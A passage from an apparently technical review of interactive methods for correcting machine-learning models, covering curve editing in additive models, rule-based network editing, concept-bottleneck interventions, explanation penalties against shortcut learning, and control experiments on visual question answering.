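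The asthma "curve" has only two points, yes and no, and it again showed asthma lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In an invented example, everything else about a patient adds up to −2.0 and asthma contributes −0.5, so the model predicts a 7.6% chance of dying. Flattening the curve raises that to 11.9%, and redrawing it to +0.5 raises it to 18.2%. Either edit applies to every asthmatic patient, including those whose cases nobody has reviewed. The software also centres each curve so that its average score over the training patients is zero, so deleting one doesn't push everyone's predicted risk up or down.

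### What flattening the curve leaves

Flattening the asthma curve is close to a cause-level fix for that feature, because the curve was the model's dependence on asthma. But *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) explains that a model with pair terms can hold the same pattern in more than one place, since a score can move from a feature's own curve into a pair term without changing any prediction. Someone who flattens the asthma curve therefore also has to check every pair term that includes asthma.

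The model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, and Caruana's 2017 talk adds heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these effects too, but had not confirmed it. An asthmatic patient may well have one of these conditions, or wheezing, which the dataset records separately, so the patient's risk score could remain somewhat too low after the edit.

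A doctor would question the direction of those curves, but a treatment effect can also be too weak to reverse a curve. If good care halves the extra risk from a condition, the curve still rises, but too little, and a reader has no reason to object. Inspection probably catches treatment effects that produce implausible results and misses moderate ones.

The recorded outcome is a bigger problem, because it shows who died after the care they received, whereas an admission decision depends on who would die without that care. Flattening the curve gives asthmatics an average risk, but Caruana and colleagues say asthmatics' risk without hospital treatment is much higher. A redrawn curve could be closer to the truth, but the data don't show how high it should be. Measuring that risk would mean withholding care from some asthmatics at random, which is unethical. The edit therefore only patches the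 outcome problem, and the next model trained on the same records will produce the same asthma curve.

An ordinary test score can't show whether the edit worked, because asthmatics in the test data also died less often. A proper shift test would need patients whom hospitals had admitted or sent home without regard to their asthma. Caruana notes that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The asthma score becomes a shortcut only when hospitals use the model to help decide care.

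Caruana advises developers to leave a suspect feature in during training and edit it afterwards, because removing it first hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. This is probably because correlated features can take over the deleted feature's role, as the scanner border did in the earlier worked example. Caruana and colleagues also warn that curves change when developers add or remove features and retrain.

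### Doctors with a curve editor

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, level it, draw a straight line across it, set it to zero, or make it rise steadily with isotonic regression, which finds the smallest change that removes every dip. Side panels show how the edit changes accuracy and which kinds of patients it affects, and the user can undo any change from a history.

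Two doctors on the research team worked with it. One had trained a model on records of children at a large hospital to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model's risk curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. The doctor suspected a treatment effect, in which staff give drugs to lower the fever and wait to see the response before treating for sepsis. Levelling the dip would stop the model from underestimating how sick these children were. The doctor also removed several small dips at higher temperatures, fearing that a child whose temperature fell within one might go untreated, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

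Some of the edits reflected the doctor's preference for false alarms over missed cases more than a belief about sepsis. The predicted risk fell for children with extremely low blood pressure, and the doctor raised it even though many such readings are probably measurement errors. For breathing rate, the doctor used clinical knowledge that a smoothing algorithm lacks, and kept a plateau in the curve instead of replacing it with a straight line. The plateau covers rates that are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment.

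The sepsis model has a similar outcome problem. It was trained to predict whether a child had received sepsis treatment, not whether the child had sepsis, so it learned the hospital's treatment habits along with the signs of disease.

For the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussion with a doctor. One edit removed the effect of asthma, which Wang and colleagues call a conservative step because asthmatics may deserve a higher risk score. Another raised the scores of patients over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as people 30 years younger. Among the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, a random sample of the training data, this second edit affected 28 and gave two survivors a wrong prediction of death, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Accuracy on this sample can reveal a serious mistake, but it can't show whether the edit would protect a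 centenarian whose admission depended on the model.

The only formal evaluation tested usability. Seven data scientists who already worked with additive models spent about an hour each on a loan model, and on average rated the program 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but they had no results to report. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) say in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* that few studies involve clinicians in inspecting a trained model.

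In the usability sessions, participants saw a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with a little. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised these applicants' scores anyway, one so that the score would move in only one direction as debt increased, and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another participant kept the trend, and another would not change it without asking finance experts. They all saw the same faithful explanation and mostly agreed about what it meant, but they disagreed about whether the model needed correcting. Predictive accuracy is the wrong test for an edit that expresses a policy in this way.

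Two participants also mentioned that lenders have to explain refusals to applicants, which creates pressure for curves that seem reasonable. In an additive model, making the explanation more plausible also changes the model, but that doesn't make the model more correct. The study's closest thing to evidence from new data is one participant's recollection that removing small bumps and enforcing a steady direction had improved accuracy in deployment.

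### Turning a person's rules into a network

A curve editor needs a trained model. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, which can instead start from rules that the user writes. The rules form a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The software converts the tree into a neural network, which it can then train.

Take the rule "if the living area is above 2,500 square feet and the building grade is above 8, the price is high". Each question becomes a pair of units in the network's first layer, one that outputs 1 when the answer is yes and one that outputs 1 when it is no. The threshold (2,500 or 8) is stored in those units as an adjustable number called a bias. A second-layer unit combines two answers *p* and *q* with

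*p* AND *q* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

Two yeses give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and one yes gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If several routes through the tree lead to "high", an output unit adds them and caps the total at 1, which is equivalent to OR. With strict yes-or-no units, the network gives the same answers as the tree. But training by small adjustments requires smooth functions, so Chen and colleagues replaced the strict step with an S-shaped curve, which makes a house just over the threshold count as a partial yes.

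The user can ask for two kinds of improvement. In the cautious kind, the software freezes everything except the biases, so that training moves the thresholds (from 2,500 to 2,650, say) and leaves the questions as they are. Users can lock a threshold they want to keep. In the more radical kind, training may change any connection, including spare units that start with weights of zero and can become new questions. The software then fits a fresh decision tree to the retrained network's predictions and shows it beside the user's own. Two sliders control how far the network may stray, by setting λ₁ and λ₂ in the quantity that training minimises:

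total loss = error on the data + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's predictions + λ₂ × distance from the user's tree

The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After a radical improvement, the tree on the screen no longer matches the model exactly, though in the study it agreed with the network on about 97% of predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with 43 people from a university, using tasks that involved predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read a trained model's rules, 14 edited the rules by hand, and 14 edited them with the software's help. To make the AI disagree with the participants' background knowledge, the experimenters split each dataset in two, by sex for income and heart disease and by building age for houses. They trained the AI on one half and gave participants "guideline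 rules" derived from the other half as background knowledge.

| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers guessed correctly, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| AI's answers guessed correctly, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's answers guessed correctly, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on the AI's half of the data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
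| Accuracy on the guideline half | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes separating the final rules from the guideline rules | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

The first three rows show Chen and colleagues' measure of understanding, taken while participants could see the rules. Editors did much better than readers, and they were also ahead when the rules were hidden. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember what they produce better than what they read. That may be part of the explanation, but the groups were predicting different models. Editors predicted a model built from their own rules, while readers predicted one trained to conflict with what the experimenters had just taught them. An editor could do well by predicting their own answer, but a reader who did the same would have been misled. A fairer test would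 have a third group read rules that somebody else had edited.

Agreement has a similar limitation, because the study measured it against the guideline rules participants had been given, not their prior beliefs, and those rules came from a network trained on data.

The two accuracy rows serve as a test of distribution shift in both directions. Compared with the read-only model, manual editing gained about 22 points on the guideline half and lost about 19 on the half the AI had learned from. Assistance kept the gain and halved the loss. The edits therefore carried over to cases the participants had not seen, although the overall effect on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant and the benefit varied strongly between tasks. However, the edits largely relied on information that the experimenters had extracted from the guideline half and given to participants. These results don't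 show whether people could supply such information from their own experience, which is what matters to a hospital.

Editing did at least transfer the information efficiently. On the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary retraining would have needed 148 labelled cases, or about 16 minutes of labelling, to match the assisted group.

A preliminary study with 14 people helps to explain why manual editors gave up so much accuracy. They wrote rules for the same three tasks with an accuracy figure on the screen. The guideline rules scored higher than theirs, but most of them preferred rules that "made sense" to them. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The practitioners who deleted words from the film-review classifier behaved in much the same way. What these 14 did want was help with numbers, because they had views on which attributes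 mattered but no idea where to put the cut-offs. (They appear to be the same people as the manual group in the main study, since the paper labels both groups E1 to E14 and analyses the earlier group's predictions alongside the main results. If so, the two findings are not independent.)

Preferring sensible rules is not necessarily a mistake, because they may hold up better than more accurate ones when the data change, but the preliminary study didn't test that. In the main study, users of the assisted version accepted 90% of the software's suggested edits. Many of the suggestions were probably good, but one participant accepted the removal of house age, saying "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". That sounds more like automation bias, which other experiments have measured directly.

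### Changing a concept in a single case

Pixels have no curves or rules that a person could edit. A concept bottleneck model gets round this by splitting the prediction into two steps:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*)

The first network, *g*, takes an image *x* and estimates a list of concept values *c*, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second, *f*, computes the answer *y* from that list alone. A person who disagrees with a concept's value can move its slider, and *f* immediately recalculates the answer. Researchers call this an intervention. The model's inventors had shown that accuracy rises when a program replaces wrong concept values with the true ones, but that program was given the true values, so it didn't have to decide which concepts were wrong.

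Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested the sliders with people in two experiments, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They had help from a model that used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten images. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model suggesting moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate, and the rest had one that was 81.3% accurate because the researchers had trained it on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens. Within each half,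 some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them.

| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed a concept, out of those who could | 7 of 12 | 23 of 52 |
| Changes made | 93 | 243 |
| Classed as correcting an error | 48 | 83 |
| Classed as exploring the model | 45 | 160 |
| Changes that altered the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Furby and colleagues inferred the purpose of each change from how people moved the slider. They counted a change as an error correction if the person moved the concept only once and left it within 0.1 of either end, and as exploration otherwise. This split is approximate, because a doctor who thought "scale" was probably present and set it to 0.7 would count as exploring. The last row is more reliable. Only 43 of the 336 changes, about one in eight, altered the answer.

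Changing concepts hardly improved people's own decisions. Doctors who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, though with 12 doctors the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points. The researchers also found no statistically significant benefit from changing concepts among the blackjack players. Just seeing the concepts did seem to help. Players with the accurate model chose the best move 91.0% of the time when it displayed its concepts and 84.6% when it showed only its suggestion. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

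The changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve. The exception was the inaccurate blackjack model, which had real misreadings to correct. Furby and colleagues conclude that *f* weights the concepts differently from how people would. A dermatologist can correctly mark a feature as present and find that the model barely uses it.

Doctors agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images where they left the concepts alone, but on only 65.6% of the 32 images where they intervened. That rate was the same for the model's first and final answers. Using the sliders may have made the doctors more cautious, or they may have used the sliders when they already disagreed. In the blackjack experiment, by contrast, agreement rose among players who intervened, from 46 of 60 moves for the model's first suggestion to 50 for its last. Furby and colleagues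 see a risk of overtrust here, because the added agreement did not reliably improve play.

### Why the correction disappears

The model did not change in any of these sessions. An intervention overwrites one entry in *c* for one image and leaves the parameters of *g* and *f* unchanged, so *g* repeats its error on similar images. If the model misreads an unfamiliar seven, a blackjack player can fix the total for that hand but will have to correct the next such seven too. Consistent with this, players kept making about two changes per move throughout the session when the blackjack model had misread a concept, although interventions generally became rarer as people got used to a model.

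This is an override, as defined earlier, but of the evidence for the answer rather than the answer itself. It could become a lasting correction in several ways. The software could store the corrected value and reuse it for similar inputs, which would help only as far as its measure of similarity is reliable. Developers could add the corrected images to the training data and retrain *g* to read the unfamiliar cards. That would repair misreadings but not a concept that *f* weighs wrongly. To fix that, someone has to change *f* itself, for example by removing the concept from its inputs, as experimenters have done with game-playing agents that had learned the wrong goal.

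The sliders can still help a person decide which of these repairs a model needs. If correcting a concept also corrects the answer, the fault is probably in *g*. If the answer is still wrong, the fault may be in how *f* uses the concepts, or the list of concepts may omit something the answer depends on. More labelled images of the same concepts would fix neither problem.

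## Plant researchers who marked the wrong evidence in images

Unlike moving a concept slider, marking a region on a saliency map can have a lasting effect, because developers can retrain the network to depend less on that region. In an early example from plant science, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (*Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons*, 2020) trained networks to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves, found that the networks were using the jelly under the leaves, and retrained them to ignore it.

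### Leaves on agar

The plants had Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. The researchers sprayed plants with spores, waited 9 to 19 days, cut small discs from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They took images of each disc daily for five days. The dataset has 2,410 images, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from infected ones. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

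One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record brightness at many wavelengths, including some beyond human vision. Schramowski and colleagues put all the images of each disc in either the training data or the test data, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising individual discs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy and on infected samples, because a network that labelled every sample "infected" would score 79% on plain accuracy. The colour network scored 89% and the hyperspectral one 99%.

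To see what the networks depended on, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a saliency method that shows which parts of a network's last image-processing layer most increase the score for a class. They then grouped similar maps. For healthy discs, the hyperspectral network's maps covered much of the leaf. For infected discs, they highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The colour network's maps highlighted spots when there were any and often the agar when there were none.

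Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently in healthy and infected samples. Whatever its cause, this difference would be useless in a field, where beet leaves aren't on agar.

### A cost for sensitivity to marked regions

A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this judgement into a mask for every image, with a 1 at each background point and a 0 at each point on the leaf. They then retrained the networks with a penalty that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had introduced. In its original form, training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

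L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- *n* numbers the training images, *k* the classes and *j* the pixels.
- yₙₖ is 1 if image *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class.
- xₙⱼ is the value of pixel *j* in image *n*.
- Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.
- ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the rate at which the expression after it changes when that pixel changes slightly.
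- θᵢ is one of the network's parameters.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, the middle term is the correction, and the last keeps the parameters small. Ross and colleagues mostly set λ₁ to 1,000. A marked pixel with a rate of 0.03 then adds 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the loss, about as much as giving the right class a probability of 0.4. An unmarked pixel with the same rate adds nothing, so training can lower the loss by making the network depend on unmarked pixels instead, if they contain enough information.

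Ross and colleagues chose to penalise irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding relevant ones because even a relevant pixel can have a rate near zero when the network is confident, and nobody knows how large the rate should be. This also limits the penalty, because when a pixel's rate is near zero, a slight change to it has little effect but a large change might still alter the answer.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, so this is a shift test. The uncorrected network scored 55%. With every square marked, the corrected network scored about 96%, as well as the same kind of network did on digits without squares.

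A program placed those marks. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues used no marks and instead trained a network, then trained a second one with a penalty for sensitivity to the inputs that had most affected the first. One such round restored normal accuracy on the digits. They could produce the better network without knowing about the squares, but choosing it over the first would require either that knowledge or a test on shifted data.

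Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to the network's last image-processing layer instead of the pixels, so that it acted on the same part of the network that Grad-CAM displays. They also retrained each network from its original starting values instead of adjusting the trained one.

### The plant networks after retraining

The journal version of the paper, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, gives these balanced accuracies:

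| Network | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Original | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral | Original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral | Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral | Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The drop on the original images was predictable because a model could still use the agar in them to get the right answer. The researchers had no test images without the agar cue, so they created a shift test by painting over the background in two ways.

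The correction raised the score by 6 points with one fill and 32 with the other. The first fill is a typical agar colour, and the uncorrected network still scored 81% with it, so it must have learned more about leaves than its maps suggested. The second fill blends leaf and agar colours, and no training image had such a background. The uncorrected network's fall to 50%, the same as guessing, may therefore be due as much to the strange colour as to the missing cue. The 6-point gain is probably the better estimate of the correction's effect.

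The correction seems to have reduced the network's dependence on the background without removing it. The corrected network lost 8 points when the background was repainted with one fill and 13 with the other. If it had stopped using the background entirely, repainting would have made no difference.

The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 on the colour network, but none fully removed the background from its maps. They suggest that the hyperspectral network could use information about the leaf at wavelengths missing from the colour images. If so, the expert's instruction was equally correct for both networks, but only the hyperspectral images contained enough other evidence for a network to stop relying on the background.

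The hyperspectral network's new maps covered only the leaf and often picked out the spots. The penalty acted directly on what these maps show, and the researchers chose λ₁ by judging how good the maps looked, so it is not surprising that they look convincing. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) later compared six correction methods and found that each improved mainly the kind of map used in its own training. On clothing pictures with the same grey squares, Ross's penalty cut the highlighted share of the square from 25% to 0% in the maps it was trained on, but only from 58% to 27% in maps made with LIME.

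### Other explanations for the gain

The plant case shows that an expert could use the maps to find a fault that was not apparent from a score of 99%, and that applying one instruction to every image made a network less dependent on the cue. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the instruction.

The plant study had no control in which the penalty fell on an irrelevant region. Friedrich and colleagues ran such a control with the same Grad-CAM penalty on pictures of clothing and digits. On clothing, marking the squares raised accuracy by 20.3 points, and marking an arbitrary patch raised it by 7.9. On digits, marking the squares raised accuracy by 18.5 points, while marking an arbitrary patch lowered it by 4.2. Marking the squares helped, but part of the gain on clothing came from something else. When researchers ran this kind of control on networks that answer questions about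 pictures, irrelevant regions helped about as much as relevant ones. The corrected plant network also trained for at least twice as long as the original.

A simpler correction might also have worked. The researchers had a leaf mask for every image, so they could have blanked out the agar and trained an ordinary network on the result, but their main comparison doesn't include this test. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison on chest X-rays from two hospitals. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one hospital, and in testing 90% came from the other. The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.70. Scrambling the edges of the training images raised it to 0.77, but applying Ross's penalty to the edges lowered it to 0.57. Another penalty of the same type reached 0.74, so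 the details of the penalty matter a great deal.

Viviano and colleagues also found that methods with better maps did not reliably perform better. On a second set of X-rays, the method that helped most raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its maps overlapped less with the regions doctors had marked. The method with the best maps scored 0.49, no better than guessing. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests on planted shortcuts. Altering the training data improved average performance under distribution shift by up to 4.8 points, while penalizing explanations improved it by at most 1.6.

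The corrected plant network may also have found another shortcut inside the leaf. After spraying the infected plants, the researchers kept them in plastic bags for 48 hours to raise the humidity. They describe the control plants as "untreated". If the controls were not bagged, the two groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to the fungus, and a mask that allows the whole leaf would not stop the network from using those differences. The corrected network could still classify infected discs without visible spots. It might have detected the disease early or relied on such a difference, and only tests on leaves from a different experiment could show which.

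A saliency map would not help much here, because it shows where the evidence is but not which property of that location matters. Stammer (2021) notes in *Right for the Right Concept* that visual explanations alone are not enough to identify some misleading cues.

Friedrich and colleagues found a similar problem in photographs of skin lesions, some of which had coloured patches beside the lesion. Penalising the model for using the patches did not raise accuracy on images without them, but it produced maps that highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, apparently another shortcut. The accuracy figures did not reveal this, so in this case the maps helped find the next thing to correct.

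### Copies with the marked region altered

The other correction method in the plant paper, CAIPI, changes the training data instead of the loss. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced it as a loop:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, often one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's prediction with a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label.
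3. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the user marks it.
4. The program makes several copies of the example in which the marked part is different but the label is the same, adds them to the training data, and retrains the model.

Suppose the training data contain ten pictures of shirts, all with a dark corner, and ten of boots, all with a light corner, so that both the corner and the garment's shape always predict the label. A user marks the corner in all twenty pictures, and the program makes one copy of each with a corner that is dark or light at random. About 15 of the 20 shirt pictures now have a dark corner, so the corner matches the label 75% of the time, while the shape still always matches it. With three copies per picture, the corner matches about 63% of the time, and with five, 58%. The figure never reaches 50% because the original pictures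 stay in the data, but a learner that picks the most reliable cue would switch to shape after the first copy.

CAIPI also allows the program to take the new corner from another picture of the same class, but here that would have no effect because the shirt would just get another dark corner.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, to which they added grey squares like those in the digit experiment. On test pictures whose squares had random shades, the uncorrected network scored 48%. One copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to 85%, the same as Ross's penalty. Friedrich and colleagues' control suggests that the marks were responsible for the improvement. In their version, altering the square in the copies raised the score by 29.4 points, while altering an arbitrary patch lowered it by 1.2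 points.

These are large gains under a real shift test, though the conditions were favorable. A program correctly marked every square in every training picture, and the copies had random squares, like the test pictures. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only half of each square, the gain from copies shrank to 3.4 points, presumably because the other half still revealed the shade. Ross's penalty was less affected, gaining 24.2 points with half the square marked and 31.1 with all of it. It also needed only a few dozen marked pictures, considerably fewer than the copies did.

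### What the people in these studies did

Schramowski and colleagues call their approach interactive, but they simulated the interaction in the plant case. The expert based her judgement on maps from a real network, but she gave it only once, and software applied it to every image. The study therefore can't show whether scientists would mark hundreds of images accurately, or what they would do if a second round of maps revealed a new problem. In the digit and clothing experiments, a program that had been given the right answer did all the marking.

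Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 students on an introductory deep learning course, but the students corrected nothing. They watched scripted sessions in which an AI seemed to learn to classify images made of nine black or white squares. The students knew the correct rule, that both top corners had to be white. In each session the AI got three images wrong and then two right.

| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations that became correct | Explanations that stayed wrong |
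|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI learn to classify the images correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

The predictions were identical in all three sessions, so the differences must come from the explanations, unless the order of the sessions mattered. With 17 people, the gap between 11 and 13 means very little, but the drop when the explanations stayed wrong is hard to dismiss.

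Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for 106 people, each of whom saw one version. Wrong explanations again lowered trust, but people who saw correct explanations did not trust the AI significantly more at the end than people who saw none. Participants in both studies could recognise a bad explanation because the experimenters had given them the rule. Similarly, the plant physiologist already knew that agar is not a sign of disease.

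### Telling a network what to use

A person can mark what a network should use instead of what it should ignore. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback on Fashion-MNIST pictures with added squares. They used exact masks and no human participants. In one dataset the square was in a random corner, and in the other its position depended on the type of garment.

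| | No feedback | "Use the garment" | "Ignore the square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random corner | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy, corner set by garment | 88.0% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Overlap of map and garment, random corner | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Overlap of map and garment, corner set by garment | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. Hagos and colleagues conclude that "ignore" feedback is more valuable, and that the better maps outweigh the small loss of accuracy. The first conclusion fits their figures. The second is harder to accept, because both kinds of feedback made the network less accurate and a better map only makes the explanation more plausible.

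It is also unclear whether there was much of a shortcut to remove. The uncorrected network's maps barely overlapped with the squares (0.05 or less), and its accuracy was close to the 89.1% that Friedrich and colleagues measured on clothing pictures without squares. Either the network had hardly used the squares, or the squares still indicated the answer in the test pictures. In both cases, the experiment can't show which kind of feedback removes a shortcut better.

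Friedrich and colleagues' comparison is more informative because their uncorrected network had a clear fault, scoring 58.3% when the shades were random. Ross's penalty for using the square raised this to 89.4%, while a reward for using the garment left it at 58.2%. This is probably because a network can respond to the garment and still use the square. But the same reward raised accuracy on digits from 78.9% to 96.6%. On clothing, it added 21 points when the masks covered only the top half of each garment. A method that does better with worse masks may be badly tuned, so its failure with full masks is weak evidence against "use" feedback in general.

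"Ignore" feedback is also more practical because people often know only what is irrelevant. The plant physiologist could rule out the agar at once, but even an expert could not have marked the part that showed the disease on an infected leaf without visible spots.

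## Human attention maps in visual question answering

Researchers tried "use this" feedback on a larger scale in visual question answering, using marks that people supplied. In this task, a model answers a question about a picture, such as "What color are the bananas?" In 2019, two methods that trained networks to rely on regions people had found relevant scored well on a shift test. A year later, a control experiment produced the same gains with marks on irrelevant or random regions.

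### Answering without looking

The shortcut is to guess the answer from the question alone. About 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a network that always answers "tennis" gets that share right without using the picture. On VQA v2, a standard dataset, a network given only the questions scored 43.0%, while the 2016 winner of the field's annual competition scored 59.7%.

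Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged this dataset into a shift test called VQA-CP. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then put each whole group into either the training or the test data. If the "what color" questions answered "white" go into training, those answered "black" might go into the test. Both sets contain the same kind of pictures and differ only in answer frequencies. The network that saw only questions fell to 16.0%, and the competition winner to 36.3%.

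### HINT and SCR

Both 2019 methods started from UpDn, a network that answers questions about pictures. An object detector finds the objects in the picture, and UpDn weights them based on the question to pick an answer.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used attention maps from an earlier project that gave people a blurred picture and let them sharpen parts of it until they could answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the data. HINT turns each map into a score for every object:

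human score = average map value inside the object's box / (average inside + average outside)

It also measures how fast the network's score for the right answer changes when an object's features change slightly, the same kind of rate that Ross's penalty uses. Training then compares objects in pairs. If people ranked the bananas above the fruit stall but the network's rates are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. A pair adds nothing if the network's rates match the order people gave. The loss also keeps the usual penalty for wrong answers.

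HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. In a network trained on the standard data, it also raised the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

SCR, introduced in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019), needs less information from the human marks, only a short list of objects that probably includes the important one. One part of its loss penalizes the network if the right answer depends more on some object outside the list than on the most influential object inside it. Another part applies when the network scores a wrong answer above the right one. For example, if the network answers "bedroom" for a bathroom because bedrooms are more common in the training data, this part weakens the link between the sink and the answer "bedroom".

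Wu and Mooney tried three sources for the list. SCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.5% with objects named in people's written explanations, 49.2% with the attention maps, and 48.5% with objects named in the question and its answer. The last source needs no human explanations, and its lists contained only a little over half of the objects on the human lists. So even in the original paper, most of the gain did not require people to mark anything.

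### The same gain from the wrong regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with the human scores replaced. They made "irrelevant" cues by subtracting each human score from 1, so that the least important objects became the most important. They made "random" cues by drawing every score at random, either once or again on each pass through the training data. Each result is an average of five runs.

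| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, drawn once | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Test scores within each method differ by at most 0.2 points between cues, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the network forget the answer frequencies it learned, which helps when those frequencies change.

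To test this idea, they wrote a rule that uses no cues. It adds a loss term that pushes the network's score for every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied the rule to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9%, between HINT and SCR.

Forgetting can raise the test score. Suppose that the answer is "no" for 70% of the yes/no questions in training and "yes" for 70% of those in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 70% in training and 30% on the test. If it loses this habit and answers at random, it scores 50% on both. Its test score rises by 20 points, although it still doesn't use the picture.

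In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer to yes/no questions in the training set, while "yes" is more common in the test set. The baseline got 41.1% of these questions right, which is worse than chance. SCR raised that to 70.3% with human cues and 74.7% with random cues. On counting questions, which probably depend most on looking at the right objects, SCR with human cues lowered accuracy from 12.0% to 11.5%.

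Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the object that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant according to the human cues. Only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this criterion, even when the models were trained with human cues.

### What follows from the control

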